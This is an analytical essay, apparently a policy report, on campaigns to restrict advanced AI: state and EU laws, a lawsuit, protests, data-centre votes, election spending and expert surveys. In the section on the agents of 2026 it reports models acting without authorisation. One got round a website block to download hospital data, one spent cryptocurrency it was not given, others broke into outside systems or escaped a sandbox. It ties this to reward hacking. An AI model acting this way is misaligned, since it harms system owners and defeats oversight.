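The campaign has had more success with safety rules than with pauses and bans, but legislators weakened the rules before they became law. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that would have imposed duties on developers of any model whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The legislature passed the bill over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it regulated models based on their size rather than on how people used them, and so might miss small but dangerous ones.

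Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a less demanding bill, also by Wiener. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, co-written by Assembly member Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law.

| | California's vetoed bill, 2024 | California's law, 2025 | New York's law, as amended |
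|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No, though the original bill had one |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
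| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

California's law has changed company practice a little, and New York's cannot have done so yet. The leading developers had already published safety plans voluntarily, some since 2023, but they could drop or ignore them at any time. Now a large developer that ignores its plan breaks California law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law in this way when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied the accusation.

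There is no public sign that California's law has made any company train or release less. A fine of $1 million is small for firms that spend billions on computing. The law is on the third rung and would reach the fourth if a developer held back a model to comply with it.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the campaign had a public following, and wrote it mainly for uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Campaigners pressed legislators to cover general-purpose models as well, which became easier to argue for once millions of people were using ChatGPT. Late in 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to have such models left to voluntary codes.

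Under the final law, a developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train must normally assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. The code has changed procedure at the companies that signed, but it is much harder to tell whether it has made any model safer, because the reports go to officials and the public sees at most a summary.

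The rules on high-risk uses were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Technical standards were late, and businesses had complained about the burden. The proposal kept the safety duties on the most capable models. Far more firms had a reason to lobby against the high-risk rules, which would apply to employers, banks and manufacturers all over Europe, than against the safety duties, which fall on perhaps a dozen companies.

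### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 four American non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks.

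The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the complaint lists five such practices, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI. According to Swenson, the plaintiffs argue that the companies are already breaking existing law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. The plaintiffs also say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat. To sue under the law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and California's highest court has accepted diverted resources as such a loss.

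No judge had ruled by the day after the filing. A general consumer law seems unlikely to produce a complete halt. When the Natural Resources Defense Council went to court over leaded petrol in the 1970s, it could cite a statute that required a federal agency to act. The plaintiffs have no such statute for AI. Even without a halt, they may obtain internal documents, which companies can be forced to hand over if a lawsuit survives the first motions.

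### Protests

PauseAI is a group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI systems. Its British branch held its first protest in 2023, with two people outside Google DeepMind's London office. One of them, Joseph Miller, who now directs the branch, described the protest to Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. Later protests were larger, but turnout varied.

| Date | City | Attendance |
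|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | 2 |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the day |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | London | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Hundreds |

The figures for 2025 and February 2026 come from Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, which attributes the total of 500 to an organiser. The count of the small crowd in September comes from *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* by Torrez (2026). In October, activists held a larger, nationwide protest in the United States for a freeze on rapid AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). The count for 21 November appears in Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* and in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*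 by Mills (2026), who also covered the December march.

The largest of these crowds was about a thousandth the size of the 1982 rally for a nuclear freeze. Online sign-ups, which take less effort, grew faster. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's British campaign within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by 2030.

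The marchers also want different things. The November marchers called for a pause. Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, and Pull the Plug, a British group founded in late 2025, organised the December march. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and damage to the environment, and asks for democratic oversight, but does not mention extinction. At the February march, which PauseAI and Pull the Plug ran together, Transformer's reporter found illustrators worried about their livelihoods and many people worried about the water that data centres use. One marcher wanted a licensing scheme for legitimate uses of AI.

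### The votes on data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, have met much broader resistance. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted against the industry on 40 of 41 local data-centre measures in 10 states. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) gives two examples of how much the measures varied. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, put financial and operational conditions on large operators that want tax breaks.

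These votes produced binding rules within a day, whereas the campaign against superintelligence has produced none in three years. Wilson's scheme helps explain the difference. The harms of a data centre, such as noise, water use and perhaps higher electricity bills, are concentrated on its neighbours. This gives them a strong reason to organise, unlike the scattered public that usually faces a few organised firms. The neighbours also control the permission to build, which the company needs.

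Goldman Sachs warned investors the next morning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). The bank was forecasting what authorities well beyond the places that voted might do. A company that Edgewater turns away can look for another town, so although the measures have changed where firms may build, no one has yet shown that they have changed how much firms build.

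### Campaign money in the midterms

On the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, had fought over AI policy during the campaign, partly as a contest between AI companies. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has received large gifts from Anthropic, although *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred their use for elections.

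Supporters of regulation spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's side, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Some of the supporters' money came from separate groups funded by teachers' unions, technology workers and Democratic donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes a different tracker, which puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats.

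Much of the money went into one Democratic primary in New York City, where Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge calculates that this race accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries, and that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

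In November, Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races it had entered. The most expensive was a Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance spent only to defeat candidates friendly to the industry, and all of their targets lost. Gage advises caution about that record, because most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

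Public First's results support the caution. It backed candidates of both parties on the same issue, and its Democrats, including Wiener, won while its Republicans mostly lost. If its money or its cause had decided these races, the two groups should have done about equally well. The advertisements are also poor evidence of what voters think about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai 2026) describes AI-funded commercials that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and a Republican in Texas for belonging to it.

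### What AI contributed to the result

Gage reports that 56 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, so they evidently thought the issue would help them.

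Hashim disagrees, concluding that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Other polling supports this. Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026) reports that voters in the NBC poll cared most about the economy, and PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most voters seemed exhausted by Trump. Voters can name several major factors, many of which will not have changed their vote. The best evidence for Hashim's view is in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reports that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

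*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that both sides could be partly right: AI probably added to worries that did influence votes, such as those about the economy, corruption and a government that serves the rich. That is plausible but hard to test, because a poll question about corruption doesn't measure how much of that worry comes from AI.

The election may matter more for what Congress does next. Hashim expects it to pass a law early in 2027 requiring testing and official approval of the most powerful models, which would go well beyond anything in California. In October the pressure group Guardrails Action had warned candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). But Trump would have to sign the bill, and Irwin and colleagues expect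 the enlarged Democratic majority to split over what it should contain. Until a bill passes, the federal result is a promise, on the second rung.

### Jobs, children, electricity and catastrophe

People who call for limits on AI share an opponent more than a goal, and the goals have fared differently.

| Aim | Clearest result so far | Rung reached |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting jobs | Limits on AI in Hollywood writers' contracts, 2023 | Changed behaviour, in one industry |
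| Protecting children | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, 2025 | Changed behaviour, at one company |
| Keeping out data centres | Local bans and moratoria, 2026 | Rule, with behaviour changing locally |
| Preventing catastrophe | Safety plans and incident reports required in California and the EU | Rule, with some new paperwork |

Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. Their new contract stopped studios from requiring them to use AI or treating AI output as a writer's work. They were able to win these terms by withholding work the studios needed. Workers in less organised trades have obtained nothing comparable, and no American law limits the replacement of employees by AI.

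The children's campaign could point to a specific victim and company. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversation with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother sued, and more lawsuits followed. In October 2025 California enacted a law requiring makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. The next month Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors. It gave up part of its audience, a bigger concession than any law on catastrophic risk has yet forced a developer to make.

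In December 2025 Trump told officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety and data centres. He made no exception for laws against catastrophic risk. But support for one cause has also protected others. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike a ten-year halt on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. A compromise version had collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, withdrew her support because it did too little for children and musicians. The vote left California free to enforce its AI safety law, which Newsom signed less than three months later.

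The United States removed lead from petrol partly because of a law about smog. Local opposition to data centres could help in a similar way, by making the computing power for advanced AI scarcer. But the smog rules applied wherever in the country a car was sold, while an AI company that cannot build in Ohio can still train the same model in another state or abroad.

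## Which of the conditions hold for advanced AI

The scores below apply to the central demand of the campaign over advanced AI, which is to halt or limit the most capable systems. That demand is meant to prevent a catastrophe, so the scores are of little use for judging efforts with other aims, such as keeping data centres out of a town. The scores use the same rules as the earlier comparison and describe the situation in early December 2026.

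| Condition | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | Partial | Developers can record misbehaviour, but the feared catastrophe has no victims |
| Focusing event | Partial | AI systems broke into outside computers in 2026 and did little damage |
| Expert agreement | Partial | Many researchers see a serious risk but disagree about its size and the remedy |
| Substitute | Absent | Nothing on offer replaces more capable AI for those who most want it |
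| Industry alignment | Partial | One leading developer has proposed limits, but none has accepted binding ones |
| Few producers | Present | A handful of companies lead, and they depend on very few chip makers |
| Verifiability | Partial | Outsiders can find a data centre but cannot see what it is computing |
| Low cost of acting first | Absent | The United States and China each fear falling behind the other |

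The campaign over AI lacks two conditions that all seven effective campaigns met. In each of those seven, the technology had at least a partial substitute, and whoever acted first could bear the consequences.

### The agents of 2026

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents doing things nobody had authorised, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one case, a government website blocked a model's request, and the model got round the block and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. Another model paid for something it needed with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*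 reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations' systems during tests.

Forlini quotes a plausible explanation from Yoshua Bengio. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and an automatic grader rewards the attempts that appear to succeed. A grader that misses a cheat rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. In the hospital case, OpenAI's grader was an AI model, and it did not consistently flag the behaviour.

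These records make the danger more concrete than it was in 2023, when campaigners had little to offer except arguments. But many steps separate stolen hospital statistics from a system that nobody can switch off, and opponents can dispute each one. The concreteness condition is therefore only partly met, as it was for CFCs in 1987.

### What the incidents changed

In July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened security and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, according to the statement quoted in Constellation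 Research's *OpenAI*.

The incident with the largest political effect did hardly any damage. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into the system behind a public statistics website for Medicare, Australia's health insurance scheme. The site held totals for health spending and drug subsidies but no personal records. OpenAI told the government nearly three months later, in an email to a department's general address, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles compared it to climbing a fence that was not particularly high, and said the worrying part was that nobody had asked the agent to do it.

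Australia has so far made a promise to regulate, which is the second rung of the ladder. In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Its standards would bind every company that offers the most advanced AI in Australia and would require rapid notice of misbehaviour, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government has not yet set the fines. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, but the one on compulsory reporting is only to "consider" the idea, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The new laws could start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

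### Why no incident has matched the ozone hole

The ozone hole was the harm scientists had predicted, and it was worse than the models had forecast. The Medicare breach, by contrast, did almost no harm, though the same behaviour might be disastrous in a far more capable system. The scientists who reported the hole had no stake in CFCs, whereas most of what the public knows about the agents comes from OpenAI, which discovered some of the incidents months after they happened.

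Each incident also had a narrow remedy. Australia closed the portal and moved the data, and OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing. After the deaths of 1924, the lead companies similarly made their factories safer and went on selling leaded petrol.

Chatham House, a British research institute, examined the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry computer attack and Covid-19 to learn which crises lead to lasting rules. It concluded that a crisis is most likely to do so when nobody can deny its nature, it hurts all the major powers alike, and the field has trusted experts and working institutions. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its defences, but hardly any international rules followed, because no institution had jurisdiction.

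Three cases are too few to establish these criteria, but the criteria fit the events of 2026. The Medicare breach hurt one middle-sized country slightly, and only that country has planned a regulator in response. By contrast, governments had signed the Vienna Convention two months before the ozone hole was reported, so they already had a forum to respond in.

A nearly harmless accident can still influence rules later, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, and the AI agents' misbehaviour could similarly influence AI rules. So far, AI only partly meets the condition of having focusing events.

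### What experts agree on

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and the field has changed a lot since.

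People can agree that a technology is dangerous and still disagree about what to do. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them researchers. About 70 per cent opposed the idea of halting research on human-level AI until someone could guarantee its safety.

The most prominent warnings have since become more urgent. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. At a public lecture series in Toronto in November 2026, he said superintelligence was closer than expected and nobody knew how to keep it under control. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told the same audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic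 researcher, decided to leave the industry that September and thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*.

Some sceptics expected language models to stop improving. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that these models lack the understanding of the physical world that real intelligence needs. But the models have kept improving, so this scepticism is a poor reason for confidence.

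Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is better because it does not depend on AI staying weak. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. Organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which leaves time to develop ordinary controls such as audits, access limits and monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that keeping AI in a few hands would concentrate power and leave society less able to cope with failures.

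The incidents of 2026 are partial evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Agents got past ordinary access controls, and a leading company's monitoring missed some cases for months. But the damage was small and ordinary repairs fixed it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Experts only partly agree, as they did about the test ban and CFCs, and both campaigns succeeded.

### OpenAI's pauses and its proposal

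In September, OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers train and test models. Its leaders said that stopping had "a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The same month, OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had done badly in safety tests, though no law required it to take either step.

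It is hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up by pausing training. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was so short of computing power that month that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training frees computers for customers, so OpenAI may have given up less than it would have at another time. By November it had released a successor to the shelved model.

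On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that all the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

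(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model assigned four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. That would be a bad result if Bengio is right that reinforcement learning taught OpenAI's agents to cheat.

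### Whether OpenAI resembles DuPont

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's sales, and the company expected to profit from the replacements. OpenAI, by contrast, depends on advanced AI for nearly all of its business and has no safer product that would become profitable if governments restricted the current one.

OpenAI's position resembles DuPont's in other ways. OpenAI wants limits that bind its competitors too, as DuPont did, so that cautious developers don't fall behind. DuPont also expected a harsher law if it waited. When Altman and Brockman made their proposal, a bill to ban superintelligence was before Congress, and a lawsuit against OpenAI sought to stop its work.

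Limits could also protect the companies that already lead. eWeek reports that OpenAI's extra monitoring increases the computing needed for development by 20 per cent and makes it harder for newcomers to build leading models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning. Big companies would find this easier than small ones. Commercial motives would not make the proposal worthless, since DuPont's motives for supporting the Montreal Protocol were also mixed and the treaty worked.

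OpenAI's offer is much closer to DuPont's pledge in the 1970s to stop if research proved a serious danger than to DuPont's support for a treaty in 1986. Constantin points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI statement that contains the proposal, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Brockman is a main donor to the political network that wants light regulation, while Anthropic has funded that network's opponent.

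The other developers have not agreed to the limits. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed for controlling the pace of development, and predicts that agreement among all the leading developers will be difficult. Industry alignment counts as partial because the companies are divided and one has slowed its own work. This score is generous, since no developer has yet supported a binding limit strict enough to stop it from doing something it had planned.

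### Substitutes for more capable AI

Three kinds of system might give people the benefits of advanced AI with less danger. One kind is the narrow system, which does one job. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, only predicts the shapes of proteins, yet it has helped biologists greatly. Such a system may be all a drug company with a well-defined problem needs. But each narrow system requires its own data and design, and many customers want a single system that can do whatever work they have.

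Bengio has proposed a second kind, a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true but would have no goals and take no actions. It could also guard an agent by blocking any action it estimated was too likely to cause harm. Its commercial weakness is that a business that wants software written or accounts settled will pay more for a system that does the work than for one that explains how. Anyone could also turn the adviser into an agent by connecting it to a program that requests the best next step and carries it out.

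Existing models are the simplest substitute for more advanced ones, because they are already very useful and a ceiling on new models would take away nothing that customers have. But OpenAI's shortage of computing power in September came from demand for Astra, its newest model, which suggests that many buyers will not settle for last year's models. Existing models also carry some danger, since the agents that misbehaved in 2026 were no more capable than they are.

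Governments are harder to satisfy than businesses. A state that wants AI for defence or spying wants it to be better than its rival's, so a safer but weaker system won't meet its needs. Supporters of the nuclear freeze had the same difficulty, even though a freeze would have left both arsenals in place.

Advanced AI therefore does not meet the condition of having an available substitute, though someone who considered only today's customers could call it partly met. The CFC negotiators had no finished substitute either, but they could expect one soon. No AI developer can say when safe superintelligence will be available, and OpenAI describes even a rigorous written argument for safety as an aspiration.

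### Few producers, for now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest public models, and only a few American and Chinese companies are close behind. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest circuits. An agreement among the leading developers would need fewer signatures than the Montreal Protocol did.

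Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, but that might not last. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine what a model does. Anyone with enough computers can then run or alter the model, and nobody can recall it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model close in capability to one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, and the best open-weight models still trail the leaders by some months. A limit on capabilities that bound only today's leaders would therefore give their followers time to reach and pass it. The condition holds less securely for AI than it did for CFCs, whose replacements few companies could make.

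### What outsiders can check

Governments find physical things easier to control than ideas or software. Vermeer concludes that an arrangement like the one for nuclear technology could suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can watch. If dangerous AI becomes cheap and widely available, the rules for genetic engineering would be a better model.

Advanced AI currently meets Vermeer's test for the nuclear model fairly well, because a large data centre is visible from space and uses as much electricity as a city. But from outside, a forbidden training run looks like any other heavy use of computers. Better methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer chips each year, so a limit on chips restricts ability less over time.

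In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check the computing itself:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a compressed record of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a log of how it trained the model.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and read their records.
4. They repeat small parts of the training to see whether the log is true.

If a forbidden project used 1 per cent of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of the project's chips 95 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. This compares well with the seven visits a year that American negotiators wanted in 1963. But sampling works only if inspectors know where all the chips are, and smugglers have already moved restricted chips to China. Governments would also have to let foreigners examine their most valuable computers.

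Advanced AI is only partly verifiable. A treaty could limit the size of training runs with some confidence, but it could not guarantee that the models were safe. An inspector could not learn how a model behaves by counting chips. OpenAI needed months to discover what some of its own agents had done, although it owned the computers and had the records, and an outsider would do worse.

### The cost of acting first

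In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety rules so that it could "adjust" them if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Governments also reason this way. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, mainly to keep its lead.

How strong the temptation to race is depends on how dangerous a government thinks the race would be. Suppose that two countries each have a project to build superintelligence, and that each project has the same independent chance of a catastrophe that costs both countries 100 units. A country that stops alone also loses 20 units because its rival gets ahead. Its expected losses are then:

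| Chance of catastrophe from each project | Both continue | It stops alone | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 19 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 per cent | 64 | 60 | 0 |
| 90 per cent | 99 | 110 | 0 |

A joint halt is best in every row. If the risk is 10 per cent, though, a country does worse by stopping alone. It would also be tempted to break a joint halt if getting ahead were worth 20 units, since the added risk would mean an expected loss of only 10. At 40 per cent, it does slightly better to stop, whatever its rival does. At 90 per cent, stopping alone hardly helps, because the other project will probably cause the disaster anyway. The example leaves out the good that AI might do, which would make stopping less attractive in every row. Disagreement among experts matters a great deal because two governments face a dilemma if they put the risk at 10 per cent, but not if they put it at 40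 per cent.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, infer that a rival will not accept an AI agreement that makes one country's advantage permanent. The superpowers agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only when each could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the weapons from others.

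Hatz reviews some proposals for stability without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that each power could deter the other from trying to build superintelligence alone by threatening to sabotage its data centres. This might make such an attempt riskier, but each side would have to detect the other's attempt in time, and a mistaken attack could start a war. Sharing safety methods is a milder option, though American experience with nuclear safety suggests that rivals need considerable trust before they can share complex technology.

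Countries that don't lead in AI have less to lose by acting. Australia, for example, can set conditions for foreign companies and lose little except, perhaps, early access to some products. Such rules may improve reporting, but a limit on AI capability would need the United States and China to take part, and the condition that a country can act without losing much does not hold for them.

### Speed, general use and irreversible harm

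AI develops faster than most of the technologies in the seven cases. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and the chemicals did not change in that time. The open letter of March 2023 set its limit at GPT-4, a model that could write passable computer programs. Less than three and a half years later, OpenAI was preparing for a model that might break into well-defended systems. A rule that takes legislators three years to write may describe a product that nobody makes any more. Companies can react quickly, as OpenAI did within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, but they can also stop whenever they choose.

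AI also has far more uses than CFCs or leaded petrol. When governments restricted CFCs, makers of refrigerators and circuit boards could each look for their own replacement. A limit on AI's general ability would affect medicine, software, education and weapons at once, and people in each field would ask for exemptions. It is also hard to write a definition that covers the dangerous systems and leaves out the rest, which is why Parson counted AI among the hardest technologies to control.

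The most important difference is that the harm from AI might be irreversible. The campaign against lead failed in 1925 and still succeeded half a century later. If an AI system escaped human control for good, campaigners would have no second chance. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that loss of control would come suddenly, and if they are right, AI could follow the slower pattern of lead or smog. The harm from nuclear war might also have been irreversible, and governments still showed some restraint. But they had seen what a single bomb did to Hiroshima before they negotiated, and nobody has seen anything comparable from AI.

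## What the comparison implies for advocacy on AI

Campaigners can change few of the eight conditions. For example, advanced AI has no ready substitute, and the United States and China would each fear halting development alone. But campaigners can choose their message, demands, allies and tactics, and prepare for a time when the conditions improve.

### Present harms or catastrophe

The main reason to talk about jobs and children is that people already worry about them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first among the themes, and children also did well. Existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) ranked last.

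A ranking shows which message people prefer, but not whether any message changes their minds. In the same researchers' focus groups, participants worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about automation, AI and jobs, or no statement (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). In the group that read nothing, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. About two months later, its effect on policy views had disappeared. Across the whole sample, about 43 per cent said they would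 sign a petition, and about 3 per cent did.

Critics fear that talk about extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some read five news items about existential risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The table shows how the items on existential risk changed people's ratings compared with the control group.

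| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Only the fall of 0.42 suggests a distraction. It narrowly missed significance after a correction for testing many outcomes, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. So the fear of distraction looks mostly unfounded for individual readers. Officials and funders might still be distracted, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction, though it might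 have grown faster without such talk.

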